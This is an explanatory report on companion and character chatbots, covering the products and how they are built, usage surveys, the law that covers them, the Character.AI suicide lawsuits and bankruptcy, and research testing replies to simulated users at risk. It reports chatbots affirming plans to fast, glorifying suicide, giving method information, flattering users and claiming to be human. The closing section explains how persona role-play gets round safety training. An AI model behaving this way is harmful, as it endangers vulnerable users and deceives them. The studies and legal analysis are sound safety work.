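# Companion and character chatbots under AI safety and oversight rules

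## What companion and character chatbots are, and how a rule comes to cover them

A companion chatbot is a conversational AI service that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over many conversations. It speaks as a persona, with a name, personality, backstory and manner of speaking that the software maintains from one message to the next. On a character platform, people chat with many personas, often made by other users. The operator is the business that offers such a service to the public.

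Researchers disagree about which chatbots count as AI companions. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (Knox, Bradford and colleagues, 2025) includes any AI system that provides companionship, whatever its designer intended. *Playing Games with My Heart* (Rauh, Blankvoort and colleagues, 2026) covers only apps whose makers market them for simulated relationships. Only the first definition includes ChatGPT when someone confides in it every night. Lawmakers have also differed over whether to use a broad or a narrow definition.

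### Kinds of product

Replika offers a single customisable companion. A new user answers a long survey about their desires and mental health, then creates the character, which appears as an animated avatar in a room the user can furnish. The app also keeps a "diary" for the character, which Rauh and colleagues say strengthens the illusion that the character is active while the app is closed. Nomi starts in a similar way, with the user describing a companion in free-text boxes, but subscribers can create more characters and put several in a group chat.

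Linky and Character.AI are marketplaces of characters. Linky's users browse themed sections of profiles, play slot-machine games and receive messages from AI characters and from what appear to be other humans. Character.AI is far larger, with tens of millions of monthly users in mid-2025, according to BusinessGhana's *AI companion apps on track*. Single-companion apps are hard to separate from marketplaces. Rauh and colleagues planned to study only apps with a single companion, but widened their scope after finding that most apps calling themselves companions allow several characters.

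General-purpose assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude are sold for many tasks, and some people use them for company. A few companies have also added personas to their assistants. Knox and colleagues recount that xAI added companions to its Grok app, including a character that pushed flirtatious, sexually explicit role-play, while the iOS version reportedly had an age rating of 12.

Mental-health chatbots come from a more clinical tradition. Wysa, for example, leads users through exercises drawn from cognitive behavioural therapy. This category also overlaps with companion chatbots, since Replika promises better mental well-being in its app-store description.

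### How a persona chatbot is built

Companion and character chatbots are built on a base model, a large language model that takes in text and repeatedly predicts the next token, which is a word or piece of a word. Its developer trains it on an enormous body of text. Fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller set of text, such as dialogues in which the replies stay in character, changes how the model writes. After that, the model normally stays fixed while people chat with it. It stores nothing about them, so the surrounding software has to provide the continuity that users experience.

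When a user sends a message, the chatbot's software assembles one long text. The text starts with the operator's standing instructions and the character description, which sets out who the persona is and how it talks. The software then adds items from stored memory, such as the name of the user's sister or a quarrel from last week, followed by the recent messages and the new one. The model continues the text with a reply. An output filter, usually a separate and smaller model, can score the reply for sexual content or talk of self-harm, and the software shows the reply, blocks it or has the model generate another. The software may then save a summary of the exchange for later conversations. Because a character description is ordinary writing, a teenager with no technical training can publish a new persona in a few minutes.

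Notifications and paid features are separate from the model. Rauh and colleagues left each of the five apps they studied unused for 4 hours and for 25 hours and recorded the notifications. They also bought in-app currency and a subscription in each app to see the paid features. HiWaifu, a marketplace of mostly anime characters, plays a full-screen video advertisement every time the user opens a chat.

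An operator can train its own base model, rent access to another company's model over the internet, or download an open-weight model, whose developer has published the trained parameters for others to run. The choice determines what the operator and the model's developer can each change.

| Part | Rented base model | Open-weight base model |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | The developer, which can alter or withdraw it | The operator holds its own copy, under the developer's licence |
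| Fine-tuning | The operator, as far as the developer's service allows | The operator |
| Character description | The operator and the users who make personas | The operator and the users who make personas |
| Stored memory | The operator | The operator |
| Output filters | The developer and the operator can each run their own | The operator |
| Notifications and prices | The operator | The operator |

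When xAI runs companions in its own app, one company controls every row except what users write. Elsewhere, control is split between companies, which creates a problem for regulators. A duty that falls only on the base model's developer does not cover the memory, notifications and prices that turn a text predictor into a companion. If the duty falls only on the operator, it may require changes that the operator cannot make to a rented model.

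### How many people use them

The number of active companion apps rose from 16 in 2022 to 86 in 2024 and 337 in July 2025, according to the count that Rauh and colleagues cite. The count may overstate the growth because Appfigures, the analytics firm whose data BusinessGhana reports, left out apps that had launched since 2022 and later disappeared from the stores. In the Appfigures data, 17% of the active apps had "girlfriend" in their names.

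Estimates of how many people use these products vary widely, mostly because pollsters word the question differently. Lawmakers and researchers most often cite a figure from Common Sense Media's *Nearly 3 in 4 Teens Have Used AI Companions* (2025). The US child-advocacy group surveyed 1,060 teenagers aged 13 to 17 in April and May 2025. It found that 72% had used an AI companion at least once and that more than half did so at least a few times a month. About a third had used one for social interaction or relationships, a category that ranged from conversation practice to romance.

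The questionnaire defined companions as "digital friends or characters" that a person can text or talk with at any time. According to Axios' *Teens flock to companion bots despite risks* (2025), this definition included ChatGPT and Claude as well as Replika and Character.AI. Education Week (2025) reported that Michael Robb, who co-wrote the survey, wondered whether some teenagers had confused companions with the language models they run on, though he still thought the true number of companion users was large.

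*How Teens Use and View AI* (McClain, Anderson and colleagues, 2026), a second national survey, supports his doubt. It surveyed 1,458 US teenagers for the Pew Research Center in autumn 2025 and found that 16% had used a chatbot for casual conversation and 12% for emotional support or advice. Among the same teenagers, 59% had used ChatGPT and 9% Character.AI, according to Engadget's *Nearly one-third of teens use AI chatbots daily*. The two surveys could both be right if many of the 72% had tried a character once for fun or had counted an ordinary session with ChatGPT. In that case, the 72% is a poor guide to how many teenagers have an ongoing relationship with a persona.

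The surveys of 2026 show the same spread. Common Sense Media's *AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (2026) reports that 86% of 1,204 US children aged 9 to 17 surveyed in March had used some form of AI. Of those users, 37%, or just under a third of all the children, had discussed feelings or personal problems with it. Only 5% of the children would take such a problem to a chatbot before a person. *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026) reports a Gallup survey of more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries, which put companion use at 33%.

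British figures are lower. The summary of *Eight in 10 UK children now using AI chatbots* (2026), by the UK communications regulator Ofcom, emphasises companionship, but Telecompaper's *Young people leading use of AI chatbots in UK* reports that 9% of chatbot users aged 8 to 17 had sought company or someone to talk to.

In February 2026, 4% of US adults said they used chatbots for companionship and 10% for emotional support or advice, according to Pew Research Center's *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots* (2026). Pew Research Center's *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support* (2026) puts the share seeking emotional support at one in five among those under 30. Elon University's *Imagining the Digital Future Center reports on ‘The Rise of AI Companions’* (2026) reports a much higher figure, 27% of adult internet users, because it counts anyone with significant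 social or emotional interactions with an assistant such as ChatGPT or Gemini. A third of that group considered the AI a friend.

Much of this use happens outside the dedicated apps. General-purpose assistants accounted for nearly six in ten emotional uses in a survey of 2,028 people by the UK government's AI Security Institute, according to Briefly's *Third of UK citizens have used AI for emotional support, research reveals*. ChatGPT had 900 million weekly users in early 2026, according to an investor cited in PYMNTS's *AI Companions, Video Generators and Coding Tools Spawn a New App Boom*. If only one in a hundred of them used it for company, a rule confined to products sold as companions would miss nine million people a week.

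### The example platform

This report uses an invented business, the example platform, to compare the rules. It is a character platform with 2 million monthly users aged 13 and over and annual revenue of $40 million. Users write the personas and publish them for one another, and the software keeps a lasting memory of each user. The operator downloaded an open-weight base model with 70 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) and fine-tuned it on 5 billion tokens. The operator therefore controls nearly everything in the right-hand column of the table, and shares control of the character descriptions with its users.

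### Four tests of coverage

Lawmakers can decide whom a rule covers by the size of the model, the declared purpose of the product, what the chatbot can do, or who uses it. Many laws combine two or more of these.

Laws on the most powerful models measure a model's size by the computation used to train it. California's SB 53, passed in 2025, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and an ordinary training run for a 70-billion-parameter model falls well short of that. If the example platform's operator switched to a rented model from a leading laboratory and kept the same personas, memory and prices, SB 53 would apply to the laboratory but still not to the operator, and a 15-year-old would be chatting with the same persona as before. A threshold in operations is comparatively easy to check and suits dangers that grow with a model's general ability, but users' attachment to a chatbot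 does not depend much on the model's size. Replika was downloaded half a million times in April 2020 alone, when language models were far weaker than they are now.

Under a test of declared purpose, whether a rule covers a product depends on how the operator presents it. Bills in New York and Massachusetts would have prohibited chatbots for therapeutic use, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation*, a survey of state law from late 2025. Suppose a user of the example platform publishes a persona called Dr Mira, a gentle psychotherapist. Such a ban would cover a company selling Dr Mira as a therapy app. The example platform, which describes itself as entertainment, could argue that the ban doesn't apply to it, even if it used the same character description and the same model. Operators like this kind of test because they know before launch whether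 the rule covers them, but its weakness is that they write the product description themselves.

Companies find it harder to argue that a rule doesn't cover their chatbot when the rule is based on what the chatbot can do. California's SB 243, as enacted in 2025, covers AI systems that give adaptive, human-like responses, can meet a user's social needs, show anthropomorphic features and can "sustain a relationship across multiple interactions". New York's law also refers to whether the chatbot retains the user's history and starts conversations unprompted. The Future of Privacy Forum therefore considers California's definition slightly broader, but warns that it is unclear whether the definition covers general-purpose products.

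Whether the United Kingdom's Online Safety Act covers a chatbot depends on different abilities. According to Ofcom's *AI chatbots and online regulation*, a chatbot is outside the Act if it meets three conditions: people can interact only with the chatbot and not with other users, it does not search multiple websites or databases for its answers, and it cannot generate pornography. The example platform probably fails the first condition because its members publish personas for one another. If the operator removed publishing, and the chatbot could neither run such searches nor generate pornography, the Act would no longer cover the service. Its users could be just as attached to it, and it would still be a companion chatbot in California.

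Other duties depend on who is using the service. Under SB 243 as enacted, an operator that knows a user is a minor must tell that user that the chatbot is AI, prompt a break every three hours and take reasonable steps against sexually explicit content. Two 15-year-olds might talk to the same persona on the example platform, one who entered a real date of birth and one who claimed to be 19. The operator clearly owes these protections to the first, but it owes them to the second only if it "knows" that user is a minor. The Future of Privacy Forum points out that this may depend on what information the operator collects. An operator that asks few questions may therefore have fewer duties. Lawmakers can close that gap by requiring age assurance, which is any method of establishing or estimating a user's age, but then every user, including adults, has to give up some privacy.

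## Character.AI: deaths, lawsuits and investigations

When a 14-year-old user of Character.AI died by suicide in February 2024, no US state had a law specifically for companion chatbots. His mother sued under general law on defective products, negligence and deceptive trade practices, and state attorneys general later relied on consumer protection law. Their cases test how far general law can regulate a character platform before lawmakers write specific rules.

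### The death of Sewell Setzer

Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas founded Character Technologies, the company behind Character.AI, after leaving Google in November 2021. They had worked there on LaMDA, a conversational language model, and had wanted to release it to the public, but Google refused, citing its safety and fairness policies. This account and what follows come from allegations by Megan Garcia, Sewell Setzer's mother, that were never tested at trial. The US District Court for the Middle District of Florida summarised them in its *Order* (2025).

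Sewell downloaded the app in April 2023, when it was rated for ages 12 and over. He chatted with a teacher character and a character presented as a licensed therapist, but mostly with characters imitating Daenerys and Rhaenyra Targaryen from *Game of Thrones*. Some of the chats were sexual. He wrote in his journal that he could not go a day without the Daenerys character. He spent more time alone in his bedroom and left his school basketball team. A therapist diagnosed anxiety and a disruptive mood disorder but did not know about the app and blamed social media. On 23 February 2024 his parents took away his phone. Five days later he found it and exchanged a few last messages with the Daenerys character, which asked him to "come home". He died by suicide soon afterwards.

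Garcia sued Character.AI, its founders and Google in federal court in Florida in October 2024. Google had supplied the company with computing power, and in August 2024 it had agreed to a $2.7 billion deal to license the company's model and rehired both founders. Garcia alleged that the app was defective, that the company had failed to warn parents of its dangers, and that it misled users with characters that insisted they were real people. Other families also sued. In September 2025 the parents of Juliana Peralta, a 13-year-old from Colorado who had died in November 2023, brought a similar suit.

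The defendants asked Judge Anne Conway to dismiss Garcia's case before trial, but in May 2025 she let nearly all the claims go ahead. She did not decide whether the app had caused Sewell's death, because at that stage a US judge assumes that the plaintiff's allegations are true and asks whether they could plausibly amount to a legal wrong.

### Whether a chatbot app is a product

Strict product liability appeals to injured families because it makes the maker of a defective product liable for the harm it causes, even if the maker was careful. But it applies only to products, and Character Technologies argued that its app was a service. The legal text that Florida's courts follow does not define "product" and gives only tangible examples, such as a car, a water heater and a chair.

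American courts have usually refused to treat words and ideas as products. When a mother sued over a video game that she believed had inspired a player to stab her son, the court rejected her product claim because the alleged harm came from the game's expressive content. Some courts have been more willing to apply product law to how software works. In 2022 a Florida trial court held that Lyft's app was a product in a suit by someone hit by a Lyft driver. The plaintiff blamed the app for distracting the driver, so the claim concerned a defect in the app rather than any ideas it conveyed.

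Conway divided Garcia's complaint along the same line. Part of it concerned the content of the chats, including sexual messages and remarks about suicide. The rest concerned the app's design. Garcia alleged that the app did not confirm users' ages, that users could not exclude indecent content, and that the characters had human mannerisms, such as stuttering and a row of dots that imitated typing. Conway held that the app was a product so far as the claims arose from its defects "rather than ideas or expressions within the app". She reasoned that the harmful chats were possible only because of the alleged design defects.

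This line is easy to draw for an age check, which works the same way whatever the characters talk about, but much harder to draw for a mannerism such as "Uhm", which comes from how the company built the character but is also part of the text. Conway's reasoning could also apply very broadly. A stricter design could have prevented almost any harmful message, and if that is enough to make the message a design defect, little protection remains for ideas and expression. An appeal court might well have accepted the claim about age checks and rejected the one about mannerisms.

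### Whether its output is speech

The First Amendment to the US Constitution limits lawsuits as well as laws, because an award of damages can punish speech just as a fine can. Character Technologies made this amendment its main defence. According to *Free Speech or Culpable Conduct*, from the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, the company argued that courts had consistently dismissed negligence and product claims over allegedly harmful speech, including speech blamed for a minor's suicide. The company also argued that a win for Garcia would violate users' right to receive speech, partly because she wanted a court order that would fundamentally change the chatbots.

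A chatbot is not a person and has no constitutional rights, so the company had to rely on the rights of its users. Conway allowed this, comparing the company to a beer seller whom the Supreme Court had let challenge a sales ban on behalf of the young men affected by the ban.

The users' rights would help the company only if the output was speech. Conway found that the company had failed to explain why words strung together by a language model should count as speech. It had compared its characters to the computer-controlled figures in video games, which the First Amendment protects, but she wanted to know how the two were alike. The Supreme Court had protected games because they communicate ideas through characters, dialogue and plot.

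Law360's *AI Chatbot Is A Product, Outputs Not Protected Speech, Mother Contends* reports Garcia's argument that the First Amendment protects expressions of human will. She argued that a chatbot predicts responses without understanding them, and that listeners have rights only where there is a human speaker.

Conway took a more cautious approach, relying on Justice Amy Coney Barrett's opinion in *Moody v. NetChoice*, a 2024 Supreme Court case about social media. Barrett wrote that when a platform's owners write an algorithm to remove posts supporting a particular position, the algorithm carries out the owners' expressive choice. She then asked whether any human being has chosen to exclude a message if the owners tell an AI tool to remove "hateful" content and a language model decides what counts as hateful. Conway thought Character.AI's output looked more like the second case. She was "not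 prepared" to hold that it was speech "at this stage", which left the company free to try again with better evidence.

*Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, from the free-speech litigation group FIRE, calls Conway's analysis cursory and argues that the First Amendment has barred similar claims against other media for decades. *Is Chatbot Output Speech* (2025), from the think tank AEI, calls it unfortunate that chatbot output might not count as speech.

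The objection is strongest when made on behalf of readers. Someone who asks a chatbot for the arguments against a war receives ideas, whatever produced the text, and if that text had no protection, a government could order chatbots to stop producing it. Even if the critics are right, some of Garcia's claims could survive. A duty to check ages does not depend on what any character says, and US law already lets states keep minors from seeing sexual material that adults have a right to see. The speech defence matters most for claims about the words themselves, such as the last messages Sewell received.

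### Google's part, and the settlement

Google argued that it had neither made nor distributed the app. Conway kept Google in the case on two theories. One was that Google had supplied a component, since Garcia alleged that the underlying model originated at Google and that Google took a substantial part in building it into the app. Alleging only that Character.AI used technology similar to LaMDA that Google had made public would not have been enough.

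Garcia's other theory was that Google had aided and abetted the wrong, which requires actual knowledge and substantial help. To show knowledge, she cited research in which Google's own employees had described dangers to users, and to show help, she cited cloud services that Google had tailored to Character.AI's needs. Conway contrasted these with the Twitter services that the Supreme Court had considered in a terrorism case, which were open to everyone on the same terms.

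Conway also rejected the company's argument that it owed Sewell no duty of care. She reasoned that by releasing the app, the company had created a foreseeable risk that it could control, even though it did not have custody of him as a hospital does of a patient. She dismissed only one of Garcia's claims, for intentional infliction of emotional distress. Florida law usually requires physical contact for such a claim, and the conduct had to be aimed at Garcia or take place in her presence.

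As FIRE points out, a defendant in federal court has no automatic right to appeal such a ruling immediately. Law professor Eric Goldman suggested in his blog post *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* (2025) that early wins like Garcia's might offer "false hope". Hers will not be tested, because Character.AI and Google agreed in January 2026 to settle with her and other families for a still undisclosed amount, according to Harrison Dupré (2026) in *A Huge Cache of Underage Goon Fodder Is Being Auctioned Off*. No appeal court ruled on either legal question, and Conway's order does not bind other judges. No jury considered how much the app had contributed to the death, which would have been the hardest thing for Garcia to prove.

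### What the company changed for minors

Character Technologies announced suicide-prevention resources and new guardrails for minors on the day Garcia sued. It added a separate model for under-18s in December 2024. From March 2025, it offered parents a weekly email showing how long their child had spent in the app and with which characters. After the May 2025 ruling, the company said, "We care deeply about the safety of our users," in a statement carried by the Free Speech Center at MTSU.

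On 29 October 2025 the company announced that it would end open-ended chat for everyone under 18. The change took effect on 24 November, according to the Kentucky Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026). Minors could still use the rest of the app, including a new feature called Stories, which generates a story from characters and a scenario the user selects.

There is little public evidence on how well the ban on open-ended chat for children works, and much of it comes from the company's opponents. Kentucky's attorney general, Russell Coleman, alleged in January 2026 that children could still get into open-ended chat by entering a false birthdate, despite the age assurance the company said it had introduced. He also alleged that Stories could depict explicit relationships and violence. Even if the ban is easy to evade, that does not show how many teenagers do so. The families' cases settled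 without a court examining how well the ban works.

A year after the ban, more than 2.1 million of the platform's 21 million US accounts were still registered to minors, according to the Oregon Department of Justice news release *AG Rayfield Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character AI Users’ Private Chats* (Duncan, 2026). These accounts may be dormant or may give access only to features such as Stories, so the figure does not prove that the ban failed. The minors who could still be chatting are those who registered as adults, and the figure leaves them out.

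The company adopted the ban voluntarily and could drop it. In October 2026, forty attorneys general warned that the limits were incomplete and that a future owner of the platform could reverse them, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026).

### State lawsuits under consumer law

Forty-two attorneys general wrote to more than a dozen technology companies in December 2025 about chatbots that flatter users or feed their delusions. They asked for safety testing, clear warnings and recall procedures, the Connecticut Attorney General reported. On 8 January 2026, Kentucky sued Character Technologies and its founders in the first case brought by any state over chatbot harm, according to Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Hit With First State Kids’ Chatbot Harm Suit* (2026). The Commonwealth of Pennsylvania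 (2026) filed a complaint against the company that spring.

A state suing under consumer protection law acts for the public and does not need to represent a particular injured child. Coleman's case rests largely on the difference between how the company marketed its platform to families and how he alleges the platform behaved. The company marketed it as harmless entertainment and called children's safety a top priority. He alleges that it encouraged self-harm and exposed minors to sexual conversations while offering characters from *Paw Patrol*, *Bluey* and *Sesame Street*. He also argues that the founders knew the risks from their time at Google, and quotes Shazeer saying in a 2023 interview that they should "launch as fast as we can". Kentucky wants an injunction, civil penalties and the surrender of profits (disgorgement), according to State AG Report's *Kentucky AG Moves to Shut Down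 Unsafe AI Chats*.

On 14 October 2026, eight states used the same kind of law against a general-purpose assistant, ChatGPT. Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in their own courts. They allege that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to be overly agreeable and to simulate compassion so that people would trust it and use it for longer, according to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026). They also accuse the company of misleading consumers about safety while the chatbot reinforced delusions, gave dangerous medical advice and in some cases encouraged users to harm themselves or others. The states want damages, civil penalties and changes to the product, and some also want limits on self-improving AI models.

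OpenAI replied that its protections for young users were among the best in the industry and that no system could be perfect. *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) reports that the company pointed to parental controls, break reminders and age-appropriate model protections, and asked for policies covering all AI companies, "not just one company". Florida had already sued OpenAI in June, and dozens of private suits are pending.

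In these cases, a court could find that OpenAI deceived its customers without deciding whether ChatGPT is a companion chatbot, or even a product. The speech defence is also weaker, because the First Amendment does not protect false statements that a company makes to sell something. That defence could still help OpenAI against the complaint that ChatGPT is too agreeable, because that complaint is about how the chatbot talks.

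Lawsuits over children's safety can involve large sums. *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* (Levy, 2026) reports that the states sued after Meta settled such claims for $18 billion. Meta's settlement concerned social media, however, and no court has yet ruled on the states' claims about ChatGPT.

### The Federal Trade Commission's inquiry

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer-protection agency, began a national inquiry on 11 September 2025 and sent orders to Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, its parent company Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI. The FTC asked how each company makes money from engagement, how it develops and approves characters, and how it tests for harm before and after launch. It also asked what the companies tell users and parents about risks, how they enforce age limits, and what they do with the personal information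 in conversations.

The FTC used section 6(b) of the FTC Act, which lets it compel companies to answer questions for a study without suspecting any of them of a violation. This power is well suited to obtaining information that outsiders cannot see, such as an operator's internal test results. However, a 6(b) study leads only to a non-binding report. To force a company to change its conduct, the FTC would have to bring a separate case, for instance over deceptive practices or violations of the federal children's online privacy law.

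Such studies are also slow. The FTC sent similar orders to nine social media and video companies in December 2020 and published its report in September 2024. At that pace, its findings on companion chatbots would appear in mid-2029.

### The bankruptcy

Character Technologies filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026. In *An Update on Character.ai* (2026), the company blamed "significant legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds". Its court papers give the lawsuits by families and states a smaller role. *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work* (Koebler, 2026) reports that legal costs contributed to the bankruptcy, but that the business would have been unsustainable even without them.

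A US bankruptcy filing halts most private suits against the company. States can still seek orders that protect the public, but they can collect penalties only through the bankruptcy process. The attorneys general turned to the chat records, which the company proposed to sell along with the app. Garcia (2025) had told a Senate committee that the chatbots' memory captures "a psychiatric profile of our kids".

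The attorneys general of 39 states and the District of Columbia set nine conditions for any sale. *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the company's 48-page draft contract included none of them. Duncan warned that a buyer would have no duty to honour users' requests to delete their data. The first bidder for the app, Smirks and Pangs Acquisition, was only a day old, and the judge made Character.AI reveal who was behind the bidder. *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that the backer was Octave Advisors, a New York investment firm.

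Smirks and Pangs won the auction with a bid of more than $32 million. Character.AI announced in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) that the buyer would not receive under-18s' accounts or any associated data. Adults' chat histories will transfer so that these users can continue their conversations. Disney is to pay $20 million for a licence to some of Character.AI's intellectual property and for certain legal claims. The court has scheduled a hearing on both sales for 7 and 8 December 2026.

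The states' pressure may have helped get minors' accounts excluded from the sale, but some minors' data could still reach the buyer. The account of a 15-year-old who registered as an adult would presumably transfer with the adults' accounts. The buyer also gets the AI models, and Garcia had alleged that the company used Sewell's data to feed them. Deleting an account does not remove what a model has already learned from it. Jones (2026), in *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data*, argued that the court should pause the sale until it knows how the company built the models, because the company may have had no legal right to the data.

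### What a lawsuit could do about the example platform

Suppose a 15-year-old dies after months of chatting on the example platform with Dr Mira, the psychotherapist persona. Her parents could follow Garcia and sue over the platform's memory, notifications, output filters and lack of age checks. The operator controls all of these, so it would struggle to blame anyone else. The developer of the open-weight base model would be harder to sue than Google was. It may never have heard of the platform, so the parents would probably have to show that the model itself was defective.

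The persona would be more disputed. A user wrote Dr Mira's description, and section 230 of the federal Communications Decency Act generally shields online services from liability for what their users post. But the operator's own model generated the replies, and Conway's order did not address whether section 230 covers model-generated text.

A state attorney general could act before anyone died if the operator had advertised the platform as safe for teenagers while knowing it was not. If a court counted each misled user as a separate violation and set the penalty at $2,000, penalties for 20,000 users would total $40 million, the operator's entire annual revenue. A court could also order age assurance or better filters, which the operator could not drop at will as it could a voluntary policy.

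All of this depends on someone noticing the harm and tracing it to the platform. Sewell's therapist did not know he used Character.AI. General consumer law does not require the example platform to test its personas before launch or to report what happens to its users. A teenager who gives up her friends for Dr Mira and sleeps badly for a year has suffered harm, but few families would sue over it, and those that did would have trouble proving the cause.

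A lawsuit also comes late. Almost 21 months passed between Sewell's death and the end of open-ended chat for minors on Character.AI. If the example platform ran out of money in the meantime, injured families would have to seek payment alongside its other creditors, and the stored memories of 2 million users could be among the most valuable assets it had left to sell.

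## How companion chatbots respond to people at risk

The families settled their lawsuits before any court examined how Character.AI's characters usually reply to a user in distress. Several research teams have tested this on Character.AI, Replika and other services. They agree that companion chatbots often go along with dangerous plans, but the failure rates they report range from a few per cent to more than 90%, largely because the teams count different things.

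Some early tests used human testers. Common Sense Media's *AI Companions Decoded* (2025), prepared with mental-health specialists at Stanford, assessed Character.AI, Nomi and Replika and concluded that nobody under 18 should use such products. Adult researchers from ParentsTogether Action (2025), a US campaign group, spent 50 hours talking to Character.AI's chatbots. Human testers choose where to take each conversation, so their results can't show how often a chatbot fails or whether one service is safer than another. Academic teams have mostly used simulated users instead. A second language model plays a person in difficulty and chats with the companion, so researchers can test every product with the same simulated people and problems.

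### Supportive replies to dangerous plans

Juneja and Lomidze (2026) created nine simulated users for *Persona-Grounded Safety Evaluation of AI Companions in Multi-Turn Conversations*. Eight had a mental health condition, with one man and one woman for each of depression, an anxiety disorder, post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) and an eating disorder. The ninth was an "incel", a man from an online subculture that blames women for its members' lack of a partner. A clinical psychologist chose the most suitable descriptions, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote the users' messages.

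Each simulated user had a paid Replika account with the companion set to boyfriend or girlfriend, and spent 40 exchanges getting acquainted. The conversation then moved to risky scenarios of up to 15 turns each. The 25 scenarios consisted of five that every user went through, such as sharing bank details, and four for each condition, such as a pledge not to eat. OpenAI's GPT-5 labelled each reply harmful or harmless, taking into account the message it answered. It labelled 15.2% of Replika's 1,674 replies harmful. In the same procedure on Character.AI, it labelled 35.7% of 1,586 replies harmful.

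Replika was hardly ever hostile. GPT-5 classed 90.9% of its replies as supportive or mirroring, meaning they affirmed what the user had said or repeated it back. Only 3.3% steered the conversation elsewhere, and 1.4% refused or set a limit. Such support is mostly harmless when someone talks about their family, but when the simulated users said they intended to do something dangerous, 71.8% of Replika's supportive replies were harmful. One simulated user with an eating disorder felt guilty about a meal and planned to eat nothing the next day. Replika praised the user's self-awareness and promised support in "sticking to your plan tomorrow, no matter what".

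Replies were most often harmful on topics that sound less urgent than suicide. The rate was 62.5% when users with an eating disorder talked about compensating for what they had eaten, 56.2% when users with PTSD talked about drinking or drugs, and 46.9% when depressed users were withdrawing from other people. None of Replika's replies to active suicidal thoughts were harmful. Its operator may have built safeguards around suicide and few around anything else. Each rate is based on only about 30 replies, because there were two simulated users per condition and a limit of 15 turns.

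The percentages are also less exact than they look. Juneja and Lomidze checked 250 of GPT-5's safety labels by hand and agreed with 86.8% of them. But harmful replies were so rare on Replika that labeling every reply harmless would have been right about 85% of the time, if the sample had the same mix as the full set. The pattern of harmful support is easier to trust because anyone can check it in the published replies.

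### Users in suicidal crisis

In *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users*, Liao, Lim and colleagues (2026) tested how chatbots respond to suicide risk specifically and found much worse results. The researchers came from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, a government regulator, and FAR.AI, a safety research organisation. They simulated six people, from teenagers to an elderly widow, who wrote in the mix of languages common in Singapore. They simulated each person at two stages of crisis. In the first stage, ideation, the person thinks about suicide but has no plan. In the planning stage, the person has a method or a time in mind, and clinicians consider a different kind of response necessary.

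The team held 960 conversations of 20 turns each, between May and July 2026, with Replika, three Character.AI characters and four general-purpose assistants. GPT-5.4 then marked each reply for nine harmful behaviours, such as playing down the danger, taking the place of professional care or helping with the plan. A reply could receive several marks. The table shows how many conversations received at least five.

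| Chatbot | Conversations with five or more harmful marks |
|---|---|
| Character.AI, "Therapist" | 92.5% |
| Character.AI, "Bully Cheerleader" | 86.7% |
| Character.AI, "Best Friend" | 85.0% |
| Grok 4.3 | 82.5% |
| Replika | 76.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 35.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 16.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 10.0% |

Grok, a general-purpose assistant, did as badly as a companion app. It recognised the danger in 85.0% of its conversations but still gave harmful replies in most of them. The companion apps offered a fair amount of sympathetic listening but rarely made the referrals to crisis services that California law now expects of operators. At the ideation stage, their referral rate was 5.4%, compared with 82.9% for the assistants.

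The products diverged further once the simulated user had a plan. GPT-5.5's average fell from 3.0 harmful marks per conversation to 1.3, while Replika's rose from 6.0 to 18.0 and the Best Friend character's from 10.6 to 21.2. In 170 of the 240 planning-stage conversations with companion apps, the chatbot glorified suicide, encouraged a step towards it or gave information about methods. Character.AI had by then ended open-ended chat for minors, so its results for the simulated teenagers presumably apply to minors who registered as adults.

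These figures are hard to reconcile with Juneja and Lomidze's finding that Replika gave no harmful replies when they raised active suicidal thoughts. Scoring explains part of the difference. Juneja and Lomidze judged whether each reply was harmful overall, whereas Liao and colleagues counted nine behaviours over 20 turns, including some that a companion app shows almost by design. The behaviour that increased most at the planning stage was taking the place of professional care, and only four of the six experts who reviewed the definitions agreed with that one. The experts did not review GPT-5.4's scores. Liao and colleagues also warn that GPT-5.4 may have reacted more strongly to explicit talk of a plan.

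All this makes the exact percentages doubtful, but it does not explain the gap between the companion apps and the two safest assistants. The same judge, GPT-5.4, scored all eight chatbots by the same rules. If it had favoured OpenAI's products, Claude would probably not have scored better than GPT-5.5.

### Why a persona weakens refusals

The gap extends beyond suicide and the two best-known apps. In *Benchmarking and Understanding Safety Risks in AI Character Platforms*, Wei, Zhang and Tyson (2025) tested 16 platforms with 5,000 questions from an established safety test. On each platform, they divided the questions among the 100 most popular characters, then repeated the test with 100 others chosen at random. The platforms gave unsafe answers to 65.1% of the questions on average, compared with 17.7% for ordinary models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.3. Most of the questions were about subjects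 such as fraud, crime and false information, so the test measures a general loss of caution and provides little evidence of how the characters treat someone in distress.

Playing a character is itself one cause of unsafe answers, and asking a model to do so is a well-known way of getting round its safety training. The model is supposed to answer as the character would, and a gangster in a story would discuss robbery. If the model refuses in its usual assistant voice, it breaks the role the user came for. Wei and colleagues found that villains and members of criminal groups gave unsafe answers at rates more than 15 percentage points above their own platforms' averages. Because they compared characters within the same platform, differences between the platforms' models can't explain this.

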